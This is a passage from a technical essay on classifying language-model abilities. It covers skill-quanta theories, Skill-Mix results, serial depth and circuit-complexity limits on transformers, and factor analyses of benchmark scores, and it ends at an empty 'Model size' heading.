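The researchers used gradients to find actual quanta. The gradient of a prediction shows how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss on that prediction. If two predictions rely on the same machinery, improving either one should require changing the same parameters in the same way. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, measured the angle between the gradients of every pair, and used an algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 clusters.

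Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model was continuing number sequences, predicting many different numbers. Most clusters consisted of predictions of the same token, but usually for a recognisable reason. Some clusters had no clear meaning.

If the theory is right, the sizes of the clusters should also follow a power law. Michaud and colleagues expected an exponent of −1.08, based on how Pythia's loss fell with model size, and measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This supports the theory only weakly, because the expected value came from a curve for total loss, whereas the theory concerns excess loss. The Chinchilla exponent, which does apply to excess loss, would give −1.34, which is also compatible with the measurement.

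### Why lower loss should bring combinations of skills

If most predictions need several skills, a theory of separate skills also has to explain how models combine them. Arora and Goyal approach this with a graph that links short texts to every skill needed to understand them. One of their texts comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To answer "Who feared violence?", a reader has to work out what "they" refers to, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. A model fails on a text if it gets a question like this wrong.

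The theory does not need a list of skills. It assumes that each text requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random, and that the rate of wrong answers falls in step with the excess loss. Competence on a skill is the share of texts requiring it that the model gets right, so it can range from 0 to 100%, whereas a quantum is either learned or not.

Suppose each text requires eight randomly selected skills and a model fails on 10% of texts. Because the selection is random, the failures could be concentrated on a few skills but not on many. Arora and Goyal prove a limit on how uneven the failures can be. With these numbers, at least 80% of skills must have a failure rate of about 31% or lower. If the model fails on only 5% of texts, that 31% drops to about 17%. These are worst cases, and the failure rates for most skills could be much lower.

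If we join the texts in pairs, a model that fails on 5% of single texts fails on at most 10% of joined ones. Each joined text requires 16 random skills, which we can regroup as eight random pairs of skills. The earlier argument then applies to pairs of skills instead of single skills, so at least 80% of pairs of skills must have a failure rate of about 31% or lower. Halving the failure rate on single texts therefore gives pairs of skills the same guarantee that single skills had before.

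By the Chinchilla formula, making a model and its training set ten times bigger roughly halves the excess loss. Each tenfold increase should therefore double the number of skills a model can combine at a given level. Arora and Goyal imagine 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be as good at combinations of eight skills. There are about 10^32 such combinations, so the model cannot have seen more than a tiny fraction of them in training.

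The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because a "pair" in the proof can consist of one skill from each of two unrelated texts that have been joined. Understanding both texts does not require using both skills on one problem. The random selection of skills is also a strong assumption, because real texts tend to call for related skills. The theory does, however, allow for separate groups of texts on subjects such as science or finance.

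### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that requires a model to use several skills at once. The test draws on 101 skills from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and theory of mind, and on 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The tester picks a topic and *k* skills at random and asks for a text on the topic that shows every skill in at most *k* − 1 sentences. With three skills, a model might have to write two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and a valid "if P then Q" argument. The researchers who devised the test took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

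The table gives the percentage of combinations on which a model got full marks in at least one of three attempts, with GPT-4 as the grader.

| Skills to combine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | not run |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | not run | not run |

GPT-4 showed all the required skills less often when it had to combine more of them, but most of this decline is what we would expect from separate skills, because a longer list offers more chances to fail. It showed 88% of the required skills when it had to combine three and 84% when it had to combine six. If it succeeded or failed on each skill independently, it would show all of them 68% of the time for three skills and 35% for six. The actual figures were 70% and 29%, so the decline doesn't by itself show that combining skills gets much harder as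 their number grows.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was merely repeating combinations from its training text. In a stricter version of the test, they removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer mentioned it by name. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill combinations and 8% of the six-skill ones. They estimated, from how often the skills and topics occur in a public collection of web text, that at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones had appeared in training. If so, more than a third of GPT-4's five-skill successes were on combinations absent from its training text.

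OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. If that data were twice the size of the public collection, the argument from five skills would fail, but the argument from six would still hold even if it were fifty times the size. Both arguments assume that skills appear in text independently, which the researchers could check only for pairs.

The scores depend on the grader. When LLaMA-2 graded the answers, GPT-4 got full marks on 63% of five-skill combinations instead of 36%, and LLaMA-2 tended to favour models from its own family. Human graders were no more reliable, since five language researchers disagreed considerably. The models also date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can combine.

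### Looking for the jumps

If quanta exist, sudden improvements should be visible during training, even in polygenic predictions. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for them in a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. Working out a digit of the answer sometimes requires carrying a 1, which is a separate skill. Grouping the digits by how the loss on each changed over time recovered the position of the digit (hundreds, tens and so on) but not carrying. At most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry.

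They then split up the loss itself. Training moves all of a model's parameters at once, and this movement can be divided into separate directions, much as a walk north-east can be divided into northward and eastward parts. Each direction accounts for some of the change in the loss on each digit, so a single digit can show several jumps at different times. In the best group this method found, 97% of the digits involved a carry. In 36% of the groups, a jump occurred after the overall loss had levelled off, whereas grouping by the ordinary loss had found no such jumps.

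The same method worked on English. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of 26 directions yielded at least one group with a simple grammatical description. This is the best answer so far to the objection that polygenic predictions make the theory untestable, because it gives researchers a way to separate the steps. But the models were very small, and the researchers chose directions in which the loss was sharply curved, which may make sudden changes easier to find. Some groups also moved in opposite directions, so a change that helped with one kind of phrase made the model slightly worse at another, which would not happen if skills simply added up.

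Other small models show both sudden and gradual learning. In *In-Context Algebra* (2025), models trained on algebra problems learned to copy facts from earlier in the problem in sharp jumps, which came in the same order in every run. Abilities that seem to build on copying, such as ruling out impossible answers, emerged together without a sharp transition. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's word fragments abruptly came together into proper words.

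The scaling laws alone cannot show which theory is right, because *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same two exponents, α and α/(α+1), from a theory in which networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel. Spearman and Thomson similarly explained the same set of correlations in two different ways.

### Skills that build on other skills

The original theory treats quanta as independent, but its lead author has since shown that learning one skill can depend heavily on learning others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) gave networks four parity puzzles with four positions each, and a fifth puzzle that combined all 16 positions. When the training data included the four simple puzzles, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined one. When it contained only the combined puzzle, none of the 40 did, even after 2 billion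 examples. When a network learns a skill therefore depends on more than how often the skill is useful.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) rebuilt the theory to allow for this. In the new version, the time to learn a quantum is proportional to its difficulty divided by how often it is needed, and the difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. For example, computing the eighth power of a number is hard to learn from scratch but easy for a network that can already square numbers, because it only has to square three times.

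They also found that the order of learning can change with the data. In one experiment, networks could solve some puzzles by building on a simpler one. When the harder puzzles were only slightly more common than the simpler ones, networks learned the simpler ones first. When the harder puzzles were five times as common, networks learned most of them first, apparently by solving them directly. The networks divided the same tasks into different skills in the two cases.

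Minniti and colleagues then looked for quanta in a small language model that turned numerals into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They recovered 13 candidates from its training history and used them to build a simplified model, which chose the same next word as the original 84.7% of the time. They have not yet tried this on ordinary text, where they say complex skills may well develop gradually.

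For larger language models, the best evidence comes from the order in which they learn tasks. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks during training. Some tasks combined others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. Models from different developers reached 80% accuracy on the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of .81. They reached it on a combined task no earlier than on its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one of the parts in 19, and before both in 3.

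The quantization model would lead us to expect this shared order in models trained on broadly similar text. But the shared order is not evidence that the skills are discrete, because a fixed pass mark turns any gradual improvement into a yes or no. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model had reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the order was much less consistent across models. If every skill arrived in one jump, the choice of mark would hardly matter. They attribute the lower consistency to weak models, which can soon reach a fraction of a poor best score without being able to do the task.

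A skill also need not occupy a separate part of the network. In 2025, Michaud and colleagues removed neurons from networks that had learned two combined puzzles, trying to delete the skill for one and keep the skill for the other. A little retraining often partly restored the skill they had tried to delete. They also cut down a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to specialise it in computer code. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed to matter least for code. A quantum could still be defined as a unit of function, just as a computer file is one file even when its pieces are scattered across the disk. That is reasonable, but it gives up the original definition of a quantum as an indivisible module and makes quanta harder to identify and count.

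### What becomes of broad abilities

On this account, a model has far more abilities than the 70 or so narrow ones Carroll identified. Arora and Goyal note that scholars have named thousands of language skills, and expect that models have discovered many more that have no names. A narrow ability such as induction would be a loose label for many separate skills, including continuing a number sequence and continuing an alphabetical list. CHC's broad abilities would exist only as groups of skills that models learn or use together. These groups would depend on the training data, so a model trained mostly on code might have different groups from one trained mostly on novels.

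The account resembles Thomson's theory that each test samples a large stock of mental elements, but it can produce a general factor in another way. Suppose one test requires quanta 10, 200 and 3,000, and another requires quanta 50, 800 and 9,000. A model with the first 100 quanta has one of the three skills for each test, a model with the first 1,000 has two, and a model with the first 10,000 has all three. Scores on the two tests correlate perfectly across these models, although the tests have no skill in common. Thomson needed overlapping elements to explain the positive manifold, but here the models only need to learn the quanta in the same order. Further factors would appear if developers used different training data and so changed the order.

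The results of both factor analysis and the search for quanta depend on the analyst's choices. Michaud and colleagues set the number of clusters themselves and said it was unclear in advance what it should be. Minniti and colleagues found 13 quanta with one stopping rule and 22 with a finer one. Carrying showed up as a skill under one of Kangaslahti and colleagues' methods but not under another. A better method can be validated, as theirs was when it recovered a skill the researchers already knew was there. But in ordinary language nobody knows the skills in advance, so a proposed quantum would need other evidence, such as recurring in separate training runs or predicting which new tasks a model will fail.

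Even with a complete list of skills, it would be unclear how to score a model. The obvious method, weighting each skill by how often text requires it, would duplicate the excess loss, a single number that is dominated by common skills and does not show which rare ones are missing. A user who wants help with tax law may care about a skill that one page in a million requires. Developers also train models further after they learn to predict text, so the finished model may no longer follow the skills' order of frequency in the original data.

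Skill-Mix suggests sampling as a partial solution. A tester who picks skills at random from a long list can estimate what share of them a model has without testing every one. But someone still has to write the list, and Yu and colleagues took theirs from textbooks written for people.

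## Sorting machine abilities by the serial computation a task needs

The design of language models suggests classifying tasks by how many sequential steps they need, which does not require a list of skills. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass a text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each new token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel but needs the output of the layer below, so a longer text adds parallel work but no sequential steps. Some tasks seem to need more sequential steps as they get longer. If so, a transformer that has to answer immediately will fail on them when they are long enough, however well it is trained.

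A task's serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. Ten people can find ten library books in about the time one person takes to find one. They cannot speed up a ten-clue treasure hunt in the same way, because each clue gives the location of the next. Both tasks involve ten searches, but the library task has a depth of one and the treasure hunt a depth of ten.

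### Three classes of problem

Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem requires. They often model the computation as a circuit of gates, each of which applies a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the total number of gates. In the classes below, size can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

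- TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input gets. A gate may take any number of inputs, and some gates report whether most of their inputs are 1. These majority gates make it possible to count in a few layers, so TC0 includes sorting a list and adding up a long column of numbers.
- NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input adds only a fixed number of layers.
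- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The steps may all have to come in sequence.

NC1 includes all of TC0, and P includes all of NC1.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that anything a transformer can compute in a single pass is in TC0, provided that the number of bits it uses to store each number grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. That is roughly 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million, which is enough to count the tokens. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that write no intermediate text place them inside TC0.

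### Intermediate text as extra steps

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass through the layers can build on the result of the last one. A model with 50 layers that writes 200 tokens before answering can run about 10,000 layers in sequence instead of 50.

How much this adds depends on how much the model may write. If it may write about as many tokens as the input contains, it can handle every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a device with a fixed number of states can recognise by reading each string once from left to right. A turnstile that is either locked or unlocked is such a device. The proofs typically have the transformer imitate the device and write down its state after each symbol. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of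 Transformers with Chain of Thought*, also considered longer chains. If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit, they can run any computer program.

Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached a related result in 2024 under the stricter assumption that the number of bits stays the same regardless of text length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a chain of thought lets a transformer with few layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need more layers for every extra step.

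Which tasks count as serial depends on the numerical precision a model is assumed to have. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of parity, here the task of deciding whether the number of ones across all the digits of a string is odd or even. Theorists have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that a single pass with a fixed number of bits of precision cannot solve parity for long strings. Slightly more precision lets the network count the ones, which makes parity easy. Real models use a fixed number of bits, but the texts they read also have a maximum length, so neither idealisation fits them exactly.

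### Tracking five cups

A ball is under the first of five cups in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 4, then 4 and 5, and finally 3 and 5. The ball moves to position 2, then 4, then 5, and ends in 3. The same swaps in reverse order would leave it in position 2, so the order matters.

The obvious method takes one step per swap. A faster one shares out the list. One person works out where the first two swaps would take a cup from each position, while someone else does the same for the last two. They then combine their results:

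| Starting position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position after the first two swaps alone | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Position after the last two swaps alone | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Position after all four swaps | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The ball starts in position 1. The first pair of swaps moves it to position 4, and the second pair moves it from there to position 3. Combining four swaps takes two rounds, a thousand takes 10, and a million takes 20. This depth grows logarithmically with the number of swaps, which puts the problem in NC1.

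Putting the problem in TC0 as well would require a method whose depth does not grow at all. With two cups this is easy, because only the parity of the number of swaps matters and a circuit of fixed depth can count them. Three or four cups are harder, but the problem still breaks into a fixed number of counting problems. With five cups that decomposition fails. According to *Topology inside NC^1* (2026), "solvable" algebraic structures, which include the rearrangements of up to four objects, give problems that shallow circuits can handle, while non-solvable ones give the hardest problems in NC1.

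David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five cups is one of the hardest problems in NC1, meaning that very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. If circuits of fixed depth could track five cups, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same class. Most theorists believe they are different. If so, a transformer answering in a single pass must fail on some lists once the lists are long enough.

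Nobody seems to have proved yet that TC0 differs from NC1. In September 2026, He and colleagues listed the question as open and called the separation the only unproved assumption in their paper. In November, *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026) still treated the separation as hypothetical, noting that a regular language like the one for five cups could be in NC1 but not in TC0. Existing methods may be some way from a proof. According to *Topology inside NC^1*, they reach their limit at ACC0, a class of fixed-depth circuits that can count remainders but have no majority gates, and ACC0 is contained in TC0.

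In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a major result about algebraic circuits, so the situation could change quickly. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this proof does not provide a way to separate the traditional classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

A transformer could handle longer lists with only a few more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that transformers can recognise every regular language if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The rounds of combining in the cup example grow at the same rate.

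### Depth in trained networks

He and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers. They used a version of the cup problem in which each token stands for one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Given a list of these tokens, the network had to output the single rearrangement that results from applying them all in order. Random guessing would be correct 1.7% of the time.

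Without a chain of thought, each network could track the rearrangements up to a certain point in the list and then lost track. That point depended on the number of layers and hardly at all on the length of the list:

| Layers | Rearrangements tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

Going from four layers to eight nearly quadrupled the number of rearrangements the networks could handle. If each added layer had doubled that number, as the method of combining tables might suggest, it would have grown 16-fold. But the longest lists had only 128 rearrangements, so the eight-layer networks had little room to do better.

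Networks that learned to write down the running result after each rearrangement were right every time, even on the longest lists. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, accuracy fell to chance, between 1.5 and 1.9%. Filler gives a network more tokens to process in parallel, but it carries no results from one pass to the next.

The experiment's control task has the same number of possible answers as the rearrangement task, 60, and uses lists of the same length. It is like moving a clock's minute hand forward by various amounts and saying where it ends up. The order of the moves doesn't matter, so a network can add them all up at once. Networks without a chain of thought solved this task for lists of 128 moves, so their difficulty with rearrangements did not come merely from the length of the list or the number of possible answers.

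### Across the human categories

A psychologist would probably say both tasks require working memory, because a person doing either in their head has to hold a running result and update it. Yet the clock task needs no more depth as the list grows, while the cups task apparently does. Digit span also counts as a working-memory task, but a model that can see the digits only has to copy them. A low working-memory score could therefore mean quite different things, depending on which tasks were used to measure it.

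Tasks that human taxonomies separate can also have the same depth. Hendrycks and colleagues put deduction under on-the-spot reasoning and calculation under mathematics. But a logical formula with many brackets, such as "(p and q) or not (r and (s or t))", can be rewritten as arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Then "p and q" becomes p × q, "not p" becomes 1 − p, and "p or q" becomes 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q). The arithmetic problem has essentially the same nesting as the logic problem, so working outwards from the innermost brackets takes about the same number of sequential steps in both.

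Evaluating nested arithmetic formulas is in NC1, and theorists believe it is outside TC0, as they believe the five-cups task is. Adding a column of numbers is in TC0. Sorting by serial depth therefore groups nested arithmetic with the logic problem and the cups, and column addition with the clock, whereas CHC would group all the arithmetic together.

### More updates without more depth

*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a test modelled on human working-memory tasks. Three people start with some points, and a numbered list of updates describes gains, losses and transfers between them. The model must state one person's final total. The researchers vary the number of updates from 3 to 100 and compare results when the model may and may not write out its working.

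The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off. In the main condition, models had to reply with a single number in at most 16 tokens. They got 84.9% of one-step sums right but only 31.7% of problems with three, five or seven updates. Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three updates to 0.8% with 100, and no model got more than two of the 20 problems right at any length from 50 updates onwards. GPT-5.2 did best on problems with three, five or seven updates, with 56 of 60 correct, but got only 21 of 140 right when there were 10 or more.

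When Hou and colleagues let the models write up to 512 tokens and told them to think step by step, accuracy on the short lists rose from 31.7% to 88.0%. The researchers note that the order of the updates does not affect the answer. The final total is the starting value plus all the changes, and adding a list of numbers is in TC0. More updates therefore make the list longer without making the task more serial in the theorists' sense, so the gain in accuracy does not demonstrate that written steps make up for a shortage of layers.

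The poor scores therefore need another explanation. The models may never have learned to pick out the relevant changes and add them all at once, although a network of fixed depth could in principle do so. Many updates also concern other people, and in the problems with 100 updates, typically only about 45 affected the person in question.

Some of the failures on short lists came from the limit on reply length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 because all its replies ran past the 16-token limit, but it got all 60 right with the same prompt and a limit of 512. Across all the models, the higher limit alone raised accuracy to 51%, counting the last number in each reply as the answer. The limit does not explain the failures on the longest lists, where 326 of 360 replies contained a single wrong number.

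Hou and colleagues also checked whether the scores correlate with performance on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools. The rank correlation was .45 for tracking points and .72 for one-step sums. With only 18 models, the difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the tracking task captures something important that simple arithmetic misses.

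This task would test serial depth if five people repeatedly swapped totals ("Leo and Carol swap scores"). The order of the updates would then matter, and finding someone's final total would be the cup problem. Comparing this version with the original, using the same number of updates, would show how much of the decline comes from depth.

### Where the theory stops

The theorems concern what happens as inputs grow without limit. They do not rule out success at any particular length, because a large enough circuit could store the answer to every possible input of that length. We therefore cannot use them to determine whether a model with 60 layers can track 20 swaps in one pass.

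Most of the theory also concerns the worst case, so a fixed-depth circuit that fails a task in theory might still get nearly all inputs right. He and colleagues therefore define a task's "ceiling" as the best accuracy that circuits of a given depth and size can reach on typical inputs. For long random lists of their 60 rearrangements, the ceiling is barely above chance if TC0 and NC1 differ. For most practical tasks, including competition maths, nobody knows the ceiling.

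Training may not teach a transformer a task that it could in principle perform. In one task, He and colleagues combined rearrangements of four objects with a counter that runs from 0 to 4. A fixed-depth circuit can solve this task perfectly, but their networks were right only a quarter of the time on long lists. They had learned the part that depends on counting and guessed the rest.

Training also seems to explain a result that He and colleagues attribute to depth. Only networks that learned to write down every running result succeeded, while those that wrote down only some stayed at chance. But a four-layer network could track about 30 rearrangements in a single pass when training supplied the correct running result at every position, so a network that deep should easily have been able to skip a few results in a written chain.

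The same seems true of larger models. He and colleagues described the 60 rearrangements to several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models as rotations of an object. Without a chain of thought, no model was right more than 3% of the time, even with only four rotations. Four rotations should not exhaust the depth of these models, which have dozens of layers. They also did just as badly on the equivalent of the clock task. Presumably they had never learned to do such problems without writing out the steps. In cases like this, how often a skill comes up in the training data may matter more than depth.

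We should therefore be careful about inferring a task's depth from how much a chain of thought helps. He and colleagues deleted the chains of thought of four models on competition maths problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on one set of problems, and one model's accuracy fell by 82 points on another. They reasonably attribute the remaining accuracy to problems that the models can solve without serial computation. But some of the problems the models could no longer solve may not require serial computation either, because writing also helps a model with shallow tasks that it has not learned to do in one pass, as the points test suggests.

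Chains of thought and tools also change how much serial computation a system can do. A model can write a short program that performs a million swaps and have a computer run it, so the swaps still happen one after another, but outside the model. A task's serial depth may be the same for every solver, but whether that depth is an obstacle depends on how many tokens the model may write and which tools it has.

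### From complexity classes to a scale

A tester needs to know how many dependent steps a particular task takes, such as tracking 200 swaps of cups. Complexity classes don't give that number, and because the separations between them are unproved, nobody can be sure of the minimum. In practice, the tester can count the steps in the best known method, though someone may find a shorter one. The tester must also say what counts as a step. Tracking 200 swaps takes 200 steps if each step applies one swap, but only eight if each step can combine neighboring sequences of swaps in pairs, all at the same time.

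Researchers also disagree about which tasks count as serial. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems need more sequential computation, which extra parallel hardware cannot replace. It classes problems as serial if they fall outside TC, which is much larger than TC0 and allows depth to grow as any fixed power of the logarithm of the input's length. By that standard five-cup tracking is a parallel problem, though He and colleagues treat it as a model case of a serial one. The TC0 standard is more useful for asking what an ordinary transformer can do in one pass, while the TC standard suits a developer deciding whether more processors would help. The TC standard, too, depends on an unproved assumption, that some problems in P are outside TC.

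Matched tasks like the cups and the clock would help validate a scale because they rule out input length and the number of possible answers as causes of a difference in scores. For realistic tasks, *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* proposes varying the ratio of serial to parallel computation. A tester might let a model write 10,000 tokens in one long chain, or write 20 separate chains of 500 tokens and give the most common answer. If the long chain does much better with the same total number of tokens, the task probably needs serial depth, or at least the model's method does.

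Such a scale would still leave out many of the differences people care about. Recalling the capital of Mongolia and recognising sarcasm may both be shallow tasks, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* also acknowledges that, for especially hard problems, the amount of computation may matter more than its order. Serial depth is best treated as one property of a task, rated alongside the knowledge the task requires and the length of its input.

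## Which dimensions separate one model from another

Skill quanta and serial depth come from theories of how models learn and compute. Researchers can also look for dimensions as psychologists did with people, by giving models many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together, without imposing a grouping in advance. Models meet the preconditions for factor analysis less well than people do, but no other method shows so directly how models differ.

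In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together accounted for 82% of the variance. They called one comprehension, because tasks such as answering questions about a passage loaded on it, and another reasoning, because maths and pattern puzzles loaded on it. The third, language modelling, was skill at predicting ordinary text and has no counterpart in CHC.

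The sample was small for such an analysis, and two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, had made 17 of the 29 models. The three factors also fitted the data poorly, scoring .70 on a common index of fit for which researchers usually want at least .90. A second method that works better with small samples produced much the same groups, so the first method probably did not create them, but they might still have been particular to those models.

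The study also found that bigger models tended to score higher on all three factors. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (.44) but worse language modelling (−.50). This makes sense, because instruction tuning teaches a model to answer a question instead of continuing the text. Some of the differences between these models therefore probably came from their developers' decisions about whether to use instruction tuning.

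### One large component

Many later studies use principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from one test-taker to another. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. Unlike factor analysis, the method does not separate the variation specific to each test from the variation that tests share.

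Suppose that models take two maths tests and two verbal tests. Tests of the same kind correlate .8, and a maths test correlates .6 with a verbal one. The components are then:

| Component | What it adds up | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four tests | (1 + .8 + .6 + .6) / 4 = 75% |
| 2 | Maths tests minus verbal tests | (1 + .8 − .6 − .6) / 4 = 15% |
| 3 | One maths test minus the other | (1 − .8) / 4 = 5% |
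| 4 | One verbal test minus the other | (1 − .8) / 4 = 5% |

One analyst could report that a single general component dominates, and another could report two abilities, maths and verbal, that correlate at .75 (.6 / .8). Both would be right, because they are describing the same correlations. A large first component is therefore compatible with distinct but closely related abilities.

Analysts also need a rule for how many components to keep. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep those that account for more variance than one average test (25% here), so they would discard the difference between maths and verbal skill. In parallel analysis, they repeat the calculation on random tables of the same size and keep only components larger than chance would usually produce.

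*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports such an analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. It gave positive and fairly similar weights to science questions, coding, maths and games, so a model scored high on it by doing well on nearly all the benchmarks.

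The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing the work of a simulated company, relative to video, pictures and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". No human taxonomy has an ability like this. Epoch AI thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities, which is plausible because the company has focused on agentic coding.

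Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five models with the most similar results. This probably makes the table look more orderly than complete results would.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and compared them in pairs. The median rank correlation was .79 between benchmarks in the same category and .68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small gap matters because maths benchmarks are evidence of a separate mathematical ability only if they agree with one another, and agree more with one another than with, say, a history quiz (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). If we treat the medians like the correlations in the example above, the abilities correlate at .68 / .79, or about .86, which makes the categories barely distinguishable.

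Larger tables of benchmark scores give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and reports one factor that explains 75% of the variance, with loadings above .76 on every benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a first component that explains 79.4% of the variance across 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, as of July 2026. (A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting.) These two results are not independent, because both use scores from the company Artificial Analysis. For comparison, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the first component's usual share in people at 40 to 60%.

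### Release date

Part of the general component could come from differences in release date. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any two tests would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

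Researchers remove the effect of release date by fitting a trend over time to each benchmark's scores and analysing how far each model lies above or below it. When Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77%. Zhu extracted three factors, and removing the effect of release date lowered the first factor's share of their combined variance from 74.5 to 59.6%. That estimate is very uncertain, and the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

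Release date therefore seems to explain part of the general component, but not most of it. It is a proxy for more computing, better data and better training methods, so removing the trend over time also removes real improvements in ability.

Krakauer also divided the models into periods and analysed each separately, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and coding:

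| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | .72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | .90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | .73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | .43 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked because every company was building larger models of the same kind, then weakened because some turned to reasoning models and other specialised designs.

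The 64% share in the last period is weak evidence of any general component, and equally weak evidence that such a component has declined. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from mid-2024, which destroys any real correlations, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. It would do so more often with only four models, as in the last period.

The earlier fall, from 92 to 80%, is based on more models, and adding a fifth benchmark makes it 92 to 77%. Release date could explain part of this fall, although Krakauer argues that it cannot because the models within each period came out only a few months apart. The period with the 92% share lasted 13 months, about twice as long as the next one, so newer models had more time to pull ahead on every test. Average scores on the five benchmarks also rose from 59 to 80% between the two periods, which left less room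 for models to differ on the easier ones. Companies may well have begun to specialise, but these figures do not separate that effect from the other two.

### Trade-offs between abilities

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were then negative, with an average of −.24. Krakauer concludes that once the general factor is accounted for, more of one capability comes at the expense of another.

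Most of this result follows from the arithmetic. The first component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so each model's leftover scores have to add up to about zero. A model that is above its general level on one benchmark must be below it on others. If the leftover scores vary about equally across benchmarks, their average correlation has to be −1 / (5 − 1), or −.25, whether or not a real trade-off exists.

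Among the leftovers, competition maths went with graduate-level science questions (.59) and school maths went with writing code (.53), whereas CHC would put both kinds of maths under one ability. However, the second component, which reflects this division, accounted for only about 7% of the variance, and parallel analysis never supported keeping it. With 19 models, a division that small could be chance.

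### Model size

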